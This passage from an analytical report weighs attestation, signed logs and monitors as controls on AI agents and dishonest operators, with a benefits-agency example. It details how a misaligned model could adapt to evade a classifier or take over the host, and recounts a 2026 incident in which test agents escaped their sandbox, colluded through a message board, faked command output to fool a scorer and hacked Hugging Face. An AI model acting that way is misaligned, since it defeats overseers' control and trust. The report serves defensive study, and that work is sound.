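However, the server can miss tampering if it doesn't check every tag. In the Schneier-Kelsey system, a trusted server knows the starting key and can calculate all the others. Suppose the log writer last sent its entries to the server at number 100, and the thief arrives at number 500. The thief rewrites entries 101 to 499 and recomputes the hash chain. The old tags on those entries no longer match, but the thief can make a valid tag for the newest entry. If the server checks only that tag, it will approve the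 whole log. Ma and Tsudik found that the system's designers described checking only the last tag, and that checking every tag would expose the change.

A forward-secure signature applies the same idea to public-key signatures, so that anyone can verify the log without a trusted server. Neither version protects entries written after an attacker steals the key. Ma and Tsudik note that no method can protect entries written once an attacker controls the machine, unless a remote server or trusted hardware helps to renew its keys. Keeping the key in an enclave makes it harder to steal, and forward security still protects earlier entries if someone extracts it anyway.

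### Actions that never reach the log

All of these methods protect an entry after the log writer has received it, so they can't recover an event that nobody reported. Khare, who describes AgentTrace, a tool that records AI agents' sessions, notes that a proxy captures only the requests that pass through it and a wrapper around a function captures only calls to that function. AgentTrace can put a hash chain on the events it captures, but the record can still be missing other events even if the chain is intact.

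A gap in the sequence numbers is evidence only that a record that already had a number was lost. An action receives its number only when the software that captures the agent's actions, or the custodian, makes a record of it. If the software ignores an action, the next one takes the number it would have had, and no gap appears. Emirdag's draft is therefore too optimistic in claiming that a gap provides evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the capture software.

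A second record kept by someone else is much better evidence. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this approach to check bills for language models. In the services they study, an agent's software sends requests to a broker, which chooses a company to run each one and then bills the user. A dishonest broker could charge twice for one request and leave out another, and every receipt on the bill would still be genuine.

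In TokenProv, Du and colleagues' system, the broker and the company running the model both sign a record when the company accepts a request. Either can give its copy directly to an auditor. The auditor requires exactly one receipt on the bill for each acceptance, so it can detect missing and duplicate receipts. Du and colleagues ran 100 test episodes in which an attacker adapted its methods, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 validly signed attack queries. However, the auditor can match only the records it receives, so it has nothing to compare if both parties hide a request.

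The benefits agency's case database could likewise keep its own log of the searches it answers. The nightly script that bypasses the approved assistant would appear in this log as thousands of searches with no matching approval from the monitor. An auditor wouldn't need to understand the script to see that something had gone around the monitor. But if the IT department also administers the database, the department could switch off the log or copy the files from a backup. The database's log therefore needs outside checkpoints too, and the backups need a separate lock.

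The agency can also require a record before allowing an action, as CORDE does for disclosures. For example, the benefits monitor could wait for a custodian's receipt before forwarding a search. Every search that went through the monitor would then have a log entry, but a fault at the custodian would stop the caseworkers' searches.

### False entries and the enclave

A log can also contain a description that was already false when it was signed. Suppose the IT department controls the program that writes the entries, and changes it to record each bulk export as a single search. The hashes still link correctly, the signature verifies, and the witnesses countersign. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious source could insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or alter it without detection.

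Emirdag requires operators to keep their signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. But the module will sign whatever an authorised program sends it, including a false entry.

An enclave protects the program as well as the key. At the benefits agency, the monitor writes the entry from the same request it forwards to the database, and the measurement covers the monitor's code. If an administrator changed the monitor to write false entries, the quote would no longer match the reference value. To fake entries without changing the monitor, the administrator would have to exploit a bug in it or extract its key.

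In TokenProv, Du and colleagues describe an option that applies signed logs to the company running the model. For each step, the enclave signs the input, the output, and hashes of its state before and after, using a key tied to its attestation quote. The auditor checks that each step begins from the state in which the last one ended. Du and colleagues also require a separate mechanism against rollback, because without it the company could return the enclave to an earlier state and continue from there.

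The enclave reduces the risk of false entries but doesn't remove it, because some facts in an entry come from outside it. The monitor can read the case number in the request, but it learns the caseworker's identity from a login system that the IT department runs. It may get the time from the host's clock. If the entry includes a reason for the search, the monitor can only copy what someone typed. An auditor should treat these fields as a record of what the monitor received, and compare them with other records where possible. The staffing system, for example, could show whether the person with login 0317 was at work that day.

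### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to give such records a common format. Its developers are AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software. OPAQUE (2026) says its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work. On August 25, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it was taking over the specification's governance.

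*TRACE v0.1*, a preview published before the June 2026 launch, includes a sample record describing an agent that processes payments. The record is a single signed file in the Entity Attestation Token (EAT) format, an IETF standard for signed claims about a device or program. It takes its division of roles from RATS, the architecture in RFC 9334.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Standard it draws on |
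|---|---|---|
| Subject | A name for the running agent | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version, hash of the weights | SPDX, CycloneDX |
| Runtime | Type of hardware, measurement | EAT |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, whether the system enforces them | None listed |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the transcript, number of calls | MCP, A2A |
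| Build provenance | Which build system produced the software | SLSA |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result | EAR |
| Transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | SCITT |

Much of this would suit the benefits agency. The policy field shows whether the system is enforcing its rules, which would help reveal a monitor that someone had switched to "log only". For the tool transcript, the record holds only a hash and a count, so an auditor who wanted to know what the payments agent's three tool calls did would need the transcript itself.

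The sample's model field gives a hash for the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A company that reaches such a model over the internet can't hash the weights itself, so it would have to copy the hash from someone else. The field is strong evidence only if a measured program hashed the weights before loading them.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, a software gateway that produces these records. It sits between an agent and its tools and uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The gateway runs in an enclave, where it checks each tool call against a written policy and adds the call to a log. By default it signs one TRACE record per session, but operators can set it to sign one per call.

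Siddique says the records cover which tools the agent called through the gateway, how the policy decided each call, and which policy was loaded, but not yet what happens inside the tool. A record also doesn't show that the policy was the right one. In July 2026, the project was still working on placing each record in a public log, although the sample record already had a field for its address. *TRACE v0.1* lists NVIDIA's H100 as a supported platform, but Siddique listed confidential GPUs as future work for the gateway, so the format evidently supported them before the software did.

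He reports only the project's own tests. The team ran its verifier on a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's Azure cloud and a genuine Intel quote from Google's, and the verifier validated both. The team had not yet tested the part that handles TPMs on genuine evidence. These tests show that the verifier can read real evidence, but they provide little evidence of how well the whole system would resist an operator trying to cheat it. Neither the Linux Foundation's announcement nor OPAQUE's mentions a test by outsiders. The Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but that count can include automated downloads and doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE.

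The vendors' larger claims go beyond what the design can prove. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says of AI agents that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The company's announcement cites the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents found an unexpected way out of their test environment. A record made at a gateway would not include traffic that left by another route. It could accurately show that the gateway ran the approved policy throughout and still be of little help. In *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, Mboizi (2026) more modestly says that the evidence can show that a workload ran under recorded conditions but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

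OPAQUE also has a commercial interest in how people check the records. Siddique proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence for free, while companies charge to vouch for it at scale, much as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this could again concentrate power in a few firms. It is unclear who will host the technical work. Both announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of it from their statements.

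### Reading the log in time

Suppose the IT manager runs a script through the approved assistant, slowly enough to stay under the hourly limit. The script can still search all the case files within a week, and the monitor will record every search. But an auditor who reads the log once a month may not see those records until three weeks after the script has finished.

At that point, the agency can still use the log to see which files the script reached and which households to warn. The log also records which login made the requests and which version of the manifest was in force. This is good evidence of which account was responsible, but weaker evidence of which person was, since the manager could have borrowed a colleague's password. A manager who expects the auditor to check the log may also decide not to try.

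Reading the log more often limits the damage. A program that checked it every night for logins with unusually many searches could catch the script within a day. If the program checked every ten minutes, it might catch the script after a few hundred results. Frequent checks would also produce more false alarms, since a caseworker clearing a backlog can look a lot like a script.

Whoever receives the alarm must also be able to act on it. An alert sent to the IT department would reach the manager who wrote the script. An outside auditor might understand the alert but have no power to close the account. The agency could alert the head of the programme and let her withdraw the assistant's database password herself, or have the database suspend a login automatically until she has looked at it. This would stop the script's next search but would not undo the copying it had already done.

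## Against a misaligned model

A misaligned model is harder to find than the IT manager's script, which stands out once someone reads the log because nobody approved it. The head of the programme approved the model when she signed the manifest that lists its hash, and every later check compares the running system with that manifest.

### Why a valid quote leaves the odds unchanged

Suppose a supplier has two models that give the same answers in every test. One just tries to do its job. The other has an aim of its own, such as staying in use for as long as possible, and will act on it when it gets the chance. The supplier can't tell them apart, so it picks one. The loader checks the weights, the chip signs the measurements, and the verifier reports a match. The verifier would also have reported a match if the supplier had picked the other model, because the manifest would then have contained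 that model's hash.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. Let M mean that the model is misaligned and Q that the quote is valid:

`odds of M after Q = odds of M before Q × P(Q | M) / P(Q | not M)`

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a valid quote from a misaligned model divided by its probability from an aligned one. If the head has approved the model and the machine has loaded it unaltered, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. A 10% chance of misalignment then stays at 10%, no matter how many valid quotes there are.

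The ratio could fall slightly below 1 if misaligned models sometimes altered their own measured files and failed the check, but a model trying to avoid oversight has good reason to leave those files alone. The argument also applies to a model that someone corrupted before the head approved it, since the manifest includes that model's hash too. It doesn't apply to a file that someone swapped after the approval, and in that case a quote is strong evidence.

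### What a monitor's verdict adds

A monitor examines what the model does, so its verdicts can have a likelihood ratio other than 1. As an illustration, Llama Guard 3, the classifier that Jin and colleagues tested, caught 54% of unsafe chat messages and passed 89% of safe ones, though these figures don't measure how well it detects departures from a role.

If 100 of the assistant's next 1,000 responses are out of role, such a monitor passes 46 of them, along with 801 of the other 900. Of the 847 responses that pass, 5.4% are out of role, compared with 10% of all 1,000. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.46/0.89, or about 0.52. Of the 153 responses the monitor flags, 35% are out of role.

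These are probabilities for a single response, but the head is worried about the model as a whole. A misaligned model might leave its role only once in a thousand responses and otherwise answer exactly as an aligned one would. One passed response would then have a ratio of about 0.9995 as evidence about the model, which is hardly better than a quote.

The 5.4% also assumes that the monitor catches 54% of this particular model's violations. Jin and colleagues measured that rate on a fixed set of messages, which couldn't change in response to the classifier. A model can. It may learn from blocked attempts which wordings get through, or its training may reward responses that the monitor passes, so that the violations that survive are the ones the monitor misses. The following figures keep the other assumptions the same:

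| Share of violations the monitor catches | Chance that a passed response is out of role | Alarms per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5.4% | 153 |
| 30% | 8.0% | 129 |
| 11% | 10.0% | 110 |
| 5% | 10.6% | 104 |

At a catch rate of 11%, the monitor flags violations no more often than good responses, so a pass is no evidence either way. Below 11%, a pass is weak evidence of a violation. The agency would notice only that alarms were falling, and might conclude that the assistant was improving. To find the real catch rate, someone has to check a sample of passed responses by another method.

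Attestation confirms that the approved classifier gave the verdict. It doesn't slow the model's adaptation to that classifier, and may help the model adapt slightly, because an attested classifier stays the same until someone approves a new one.

### Inside its permissions, beyond them, and on the host

How much the hardware helps depends on where the model misbehaves, and it helps very little when the assistant does harm within its permissions. For example, the assistant could tell a caseworker that a household's new income ends its claim when under the rules it doesn't. The searches behind the answer are ordinary, so the monitor approves them and the log records them accurately. An experienced caseworker has to compare answers with the files to catch the error, and the log helps by showing which searches the assistant made. If one answer in 200 is slanted, a reviewer who checks 200 at random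 has a 63% chance of including at least one slanted answer, and still has to recognise it.

The assistant could also try to exceed its permissions through its tools, perhaps by requesting 5,000 case files at once. The monitor enforces a limit of 50 results, so it blocks this request without having to judge the model's intentions. A gateway on an ordinary server would also block it, as long as nobody had tampered with the gateway, and the enclave adds protection against that tampering. Neither version protects against flaws in the tool itself, which might mishandle a request that follows every rule.

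Hardware helps most if the model gains control of the host's software. On an ordinary server, the model could then edit the monitor's rules, copy the key that signs the monitor's verdicts, and write approvals for actions the monitor had blocked. If the monitor runs in its own enclave, the processor should prevent all of this.

The model could still cut off the monitor or attempt a rollback. The enclave doesn't protect other passwords on the server, or other machines that the server can reach without going through the monitor. A bug in the monitor's code would also give the model a way in.

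If the model itself runs in an enclave, the host's security software can't read its memory. The protection that keeps a customer's data from the administrator therefore also hides a misbehaving model from investigators. They can shut the model down, but to observe it they need sensors built into the measured software before it started.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. In its incident report, OpenAI says it ran the test without its usual classifiers, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

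The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

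The agents fit the definition of a misaligned model, though not its most worrying form. Their instructions limited them to one specified flaw. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope but joined in because they hoped to learn how to trick the program that scored their work. Many had tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

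The agents also wrote openly about their plans in their chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. METR found that when the agents discussed altering their records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. A model that kept a long-term aim out of its notes would be much harder to catch.

OpenAI gives these dates for the warnings it received. METR's investigation did not cover the company's response, so they rest on OpenAI's account alone.

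| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes none |
| June 27 | A security tool reports scanning inside the research network | Staff trace it to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, and let the test continue |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of a shared software service, and staff find that agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it, and resumes testing on July 7 |
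| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff begin stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

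The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, so OpenAI began stopping the tests eight days after the break-in started. The staff who investigated the June alert knew about the message board. But when other staff dealt with the failed service in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

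OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought, and the shared service held their messages. But OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused on its own staff's use of coding agents, not on research tests. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

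Reading so much material is also difficult. METR spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made errors that METR's staff took some time to notice. METR also couldn't rule out that the agents had misled its staff, since agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Attestation could have confirmed which model read the transcripts, but not whether it reported on them honestly.

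METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether the records were intact. METR found false output in about 7% of the transcripts, meaning results that appeared to come from a command but came from something else. OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may mean a different set of logs, or only attempts to change entries after they were written, which METR never saw succeed either. All the false output METR found came from small, obvious tests, though METR notes that more skilful tampering would be harder to detect.

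### What the three parts would have changed

Nobody has repeated the incident with a role signal in place, so what follows is analysis.

Quotes from the test machines would probably have matched throughout most of the incident, because OpenAI had approved the research model, the test and the reduced safeguards, and the agents could misbehave without changing any of them. Each quote would also have described only one agent's configuration. The attack depended on hundreds of agents finding each other through a shared service, which a single agent's manifest does not record.

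Attesting the shared service might have helped more. Agents gained administrator access to it on June 26 and installed their own software, which OpenAI discovered on July 5. If the service had hashed all new software before running it, a verifier could have reported a mismatch several days earlier. But agents can exploit a bug in approved software without installing anything, and the attestation quote would then stay valid.

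Signed quotes would have helped investigators afterwards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Quotes could show much of this without investigators having to take the developer's word for it, provided every machine had to produce one.

Mediated actions would have changed more. The shared service supplied software packages, and a monitor in front of it could have allowed only downloads of listed packages. This should have blocked the agents' messages to one another. It is less clear that a monitor would have kept the agents off the internet. OpenAI had set up the package service partly to restrict outside access, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. A monitor is also software that reads the agents' requests, and running it in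 an enclave doesn't remove its bugs, though a small program with one narrow rule should have fewer than a full package service.

The agents also gained control of host software, and this is where protected memory would have been most useful. On July 19, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An administrator on those machines could not have read keys that existed only inside a monitor's enclave.

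In an earlier theft, on July 13, agents ran their own code inside the package service and copied the key it used to sign administrators' passes. An enclave around the whole service wouldn't have stopped them, because their code would have been inside the enclave too. Keeping the key in a separate enclave would have prevented the copying, but the agents could still have requested signatures while they controlled the service, unless that enclave checked what it signed.

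At Hugging Face, the agents began with credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. If each credential had worked only from one attested machine, the agents could not have used the exposed ones. But Hugging Face serves the general public, and few of its legitimate users' computers can produce an attestation quote, so the site can't treat a missing role signal as suspicious.

Externally witnessed logs would have settled some of the doubts about the records. METR studied a copy of the messages that OpenAI collected on July 20, after agents had gained further administrator access, so METR couldn't rule out changes to the messages. Regular checkpoints held by an outsider would have shown whether anyone had altered the earlier entries. They wouldn't have exposed the false command output, which was false when the system recorded it. Witnesses usually see only hashes, so they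 wouldn't have raised an alarm during the attack.

A second record did help to identify the agents, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had made the connection from its own records alone. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, and that the name of OpenAI's server appeared in its investigation.

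Outsiders still disagree about how many such incidents there were. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of refusing to provide detailed information about the rest. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

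A witnessed register of incidents would let an investigator check that nobody had deleted an entry. The company would still decide what to enter, so the register couldn't settle what counts as losing control.

None of this would have changed the decision on June 27, when staff saw the warning and let the test continue. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that something similar happened on September 20, when OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had left its sandbox, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

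A monitor could stop a run without waiting for a person to decide. For example, the agents' credentials might expire every ten minutes unless the monitor renewed them, which it would stop doing after a serious alert. An enclave would prevent an agent that controlled the host from forging the renewal. With automatic stops, false alarms would interrupt expensive training runs, which is presumably why companies prefer to have a person decide. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

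### Linking the tested model to the one in use

The likelihood-ratio argument shows that a quote can't reveal a model's aims, but a quote can make other evidence about those aims usable. A safety test is evidence about the model that took it. If 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones would pass a test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of one third and reduces a 10% chance of misalignment to 3.6%.

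The agency can rely on the 3.6% figure only if its server runs the model that passed. If there is a 20% chance that someone has substituted an untested model, and that model has the original 10% chance of being misaligned, the overall chance of misalignment is 4.9%. If the substitute has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the overall chance is 12.9%, which is higher than before the test. A valid quote that covers the weights rules out substitution and returns the figure to 3.6%, as long as the signing key is safe and the work runs on that server. The reduction from 10% comes entirely from the test, and the quote lets the agency apply the test result to its own server.

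Substitutions can happen without malice. A supplier might release an update under the same name, or use a compressed version of the model at busy times to save money. Someone might turn off a filter to trace a fault and forget to turn it back on. Swapping the monitor would make the error rate measured for the original useless.

Researchers have already built tools for making this link. "Attestable audits", a 2025 system by Schnabl and colleagues, proves that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular audit. Jin and colleagues cite this system but chose to attest the guardrail instead, partly because a developer can then adopt a filter that others have tested, without repeating a full audit. The evaluation evidence in PAL*M could also make this link at the benefits agency.

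A test result carries over only if the rest of the configuration matches as well as the weights. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. If that estimate is even roughly right, a matching hash of the weights is far from enough to show that a good result from the public set-up would hold in a research set-up.

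A model's reasoning budget, the amount of work it may do before answering, also matters. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. The agency should add this budget to the benefits manifest, because version 7 has no entry for it and the IT department could raise it well above the level used in testing without causing a mismatch.

The test also has to distinguish the two kinds of model. If a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves well until it is over, it passes as often as an aligned one. The test's ratio is then 1, like the quote's, and the 10% doesn't change. The July agents showed some of the skill this takes. METR reports that the agents read the paper describing ExploitGym and planned around a scorer they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI used no such check, but a model that guessed correctly would be harder to test.

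If a problem with a model is found later, attested hashes can help find every copy. OpenAI says staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down by July 23, but the company found another version running on July 29. If OpenAI's machines had needed a passing attestation quote to get the key to any weights, the key-release service would have had a list of the versions in use. Each version has its own hash, so someone would also have had to record which versions belonged to the same family.

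## Against an operator who repurposes the system

An operator starts with powers that a misaligned model would have to steal. For example, an IT manager who wants a benefits assistant to score claimants for fraud already has the administrators' passwords and controls the settings, so he or she may not need to touch the hardware. An operator who physically opens the machine can attack the signing key, which requires other defences.

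As long as the manager can't sign manifests, the loader detects an edited prompt, a swapped model, an extra tool or a disabled monitor. The manager could install a different loader that accepts another signature, but that loader's measurement would not match the reference value.

Someone outside the IT department has to keep the list of reference values, or the manager could add the new loader's measurement to it. That person also needs a way to tell which software a new hash identifies. One way is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. The agency's outside auditor can then read the loader's source, build it and compare the hashes without having to trust the IT department.

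Routine maintenance gradually weakens this protection. Each security patch can change a measurement, so the auditor regularly receives requests for new reference values, nearly all of them harmless and sent by the IT department. After approving many such requests without trouble, the auditor may review later ones less carefully.

### The Grok prompt change

In May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began making remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to users who had asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software.

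According to xAI's explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's code review. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed it. The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

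VentureBeat noted that xAI named no one in this account and did not explain exactly what had changed or how the change got past review. The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok's replies to users, which are poor evidence because a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

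A signed manifest containing the prompt's hash could have caught the change to the prompt. A chat service can often switch prompts without restarting, so a hash taken at start-up might have missed an edit at 3:15. The program that adds the prompt to each conversation would have had to check the prompt against the manifest every time, and the chip would have had to measure that program. The edited prompt would then have failed the check before reaching any user, unless whoever got around the code review could also sign manifests.

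The warning would have gone to whoever received the quotes. Security staff at xAI would have received an alert at 3:15 a.m. instead of having to wait for strange answers. X could have refused to post replies from a mismatched Grok, but xAI owned X by then, so the relying party and the operator were controlled by the same people. The public would have seen nothing unless xAI had also published the quotes and the reference values. Even then, outsiders would have learned that the prompt had changed but not what instructions it now contained.

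The published prompts soon proved too incomplete to fill that gap. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed several lines in its prompt, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The developer Simon Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published versions. He noted that xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically when it went live.

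An automatic update would still rely on xAI's software to publish the right file, but attestation could remove that reliance. If users' apps had accepted answers only from servers whose attested prompt matched a published one, xAI could not have served those users with an unpublished prompt. Willison quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame July's replies on a prompt, because a small change of wording doesn't push other models that far. If the servers had also attested a hash of the weights, attestations from before and after the prompt change could have shown whether the model had changed at the same time.

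### A broader manifest

An operator who is allowed to propose changes may not need to evade approval. The IT manager could ask the head to sign version 8 of the manifest, which raises the limit from 50 results per request to 1,000 and widens the purpose to "supporting caseworkers and payment accuracy". If she signs it, every quote will be valid and accurate, and the manager can argue that fraud scoring is part of the authorised role.

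The agency can make this harder by requiring a second signature from someone with nothing to gain from the change, such as the auditor or a body that represents claimants. The loader can check two signatures as easily as one. Showing the approvers only the lines that differ from version 7 would also help, since a new limit is easy to miss in a long file.

Publishing each version lets more people examine it. The most developed example is Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company records the measurements of all the software in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. Before a device sends a request, it checks a server's attested measurements against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. If an engineer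 installed an unlisted build on a server, that server could not decrypt any requests.

Apple also removed the tools an operator would normally use. The servers have no debugging mode and no remote shell, which would let an administrator type commands from elsewhere. They can send out only logs and measurements of a fixed, reviewed kind. The benefits agency could do the same by leaving these tools out of the approved software. The IT manager would then need a new reference value to get them back.

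Researchers outside Apple can inspect the software it releases. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release and running it in a simulated server on a Mac. But Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad release could serve users for weeks before outside researchers could inspect it. Apple has also promised source code for only some of the parts that matter to security.

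The log doesn't give these researchers a veto, either. Apple writes the software, approves it and lists it. In 2026 the company began extending the service to Google's data centres, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* makes clear that its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple's approval suits the service's purpose of convincing users that nobody else can read their requests, but it isn't independent. At the benefits agency, a public log would let a welfare charity read version 8 and object to it, but it's the requirement for a second signature that could stop version 8 from loading.

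### A second copy

The manager can also leave the approved assistant unchanged and set up a second one. The agency downloaded the model, so copying the weights to a spare server is easy. The manager gives the copy a different system prompt and no monitor. The copy produces no quotes for the verifier to reject, and the approved assistant keeps producing valid ones. Each quote describes only one machine, so no number of quotes can rule out that the model is also running somewhere else.

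Key release is one defense, because it withholds something the copy needs. If only the attested monitor can get the database password, a second copy running as an assistant can't read the database. Encrypting the weights wouldn't help if anyone can download the model.

In practice, the files can get out in other ways. Caseworkers open them on ordinary screens, another team may receive a monthly extract, and somebody has to make the backups. One old extract could be enough for the manager. If 60,000 files averaged 2,000 tokens each, a server reading 5,000 tokens a second would finish them in under seven hours.

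A more ambitious answer is to limit computing outside the scheme. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines chips that could report what work they have done or where they are, and limits on how many chips an owner can link together. It also discusses offline licensing, under which a chip works only if it has a licence. A second copy could then run only on a licensed machine.

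These mechanisms would probably miss the benefits agency's spare server, because scoring claimants needs far less computing than a large training run. O'Gara and colleagues want the mechanisms to target the few developers of the most capable models, who may use more than 100,000 advanced chips for training, and to leave smaller users alone. They consider this practical partly because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Such controls might one day expose a large secret training run, but they list resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

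### Borrowing another machine's quote

Suppose the case database requires a quote before it returns anything. The manager keeps one compliant server running but connects the second assistant to the database. When the database sends its nonce, the second assistant passes it to the compliant server, collects a genuine quote and returns it to the database. The nonce is fresh, the signature verifies and the measurements match, so the database sends case files to a machine that nobody has checked.

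Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, called this a cuckoo attack. In the case he described, malicious software on a person's PC forwarded the person's security checks to a TPM that the attacker owned. The weakness in both cases is that a manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not that the TPM is inside the computer in question.

Parno set the problem out in formal logic. His model includes the assumption that if computer c claims to contain TPM t, then it does:

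`CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)`

The user trusts that the PC is physically secure. If malware on the PC passes off the attacker's TPM as the PC's own, the user will conclude that the TPM is secure and that the PC is therefore safe. But the attacker controls that TPM, so it isn't secure and can't show that the PC is safe. To avoid this mistake, the user needs better evidence of which TPM is in the PC than the PC's own report, such as a direct wire to the chip or confirmation from a trusted person who knows which chip is inside.

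Simply cutting off the network isn't enough, because an attacker who owns a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malicious software in advance. Timing the reply doesn't work either, because the delay from consulting another machine would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in signing time. According to Parno, the TPMs of 2008 took half a second or more to produce a signature, and a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times in the average signing time.

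A list of the agency's rented machines gives only partial protection, because the compliant server that lends its quotes is on the list. The database needs to tie the quote to its own connection, which engineers call channel binding. As in key release, the enclave ties a new public key to its quote, this time by hashing the key with the nonce:

`free space = H(public key || nonce)`

The database recomputes this hash, then uses the public key to encrypt a temporary key for the rest of the conversation. The second assistant can still forward the messages, but it can't read them, because the private key never leaves the compliant server's enclave.

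Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system of this kind on an NVIDIA H100. The system combines a key exchange, attestation, and encrypted messages protected by nonces. With a 32-billion-parameter model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the enclave added less than 1% to the response time, though the developers call their code an unaudited academic demonstration. Channel binding therefore adds little delay, but it requires the encrypted connection to end inside the enclave, and the load balancers described by Spina and colleagues would prevent that.

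### Permitted answers used to select people

The manager could give up on second copies and use the approved assistant as it is. Suppose the fraud team writes three questions, and a memo asks 40 caseworkers to put them to the assistant for each of the 50 households on their own lists. The caseworkers type the answers into a shared spreadsheet, which adds up points:

| Question | Why a caseworker may ask it | Points |
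|---|---|---|
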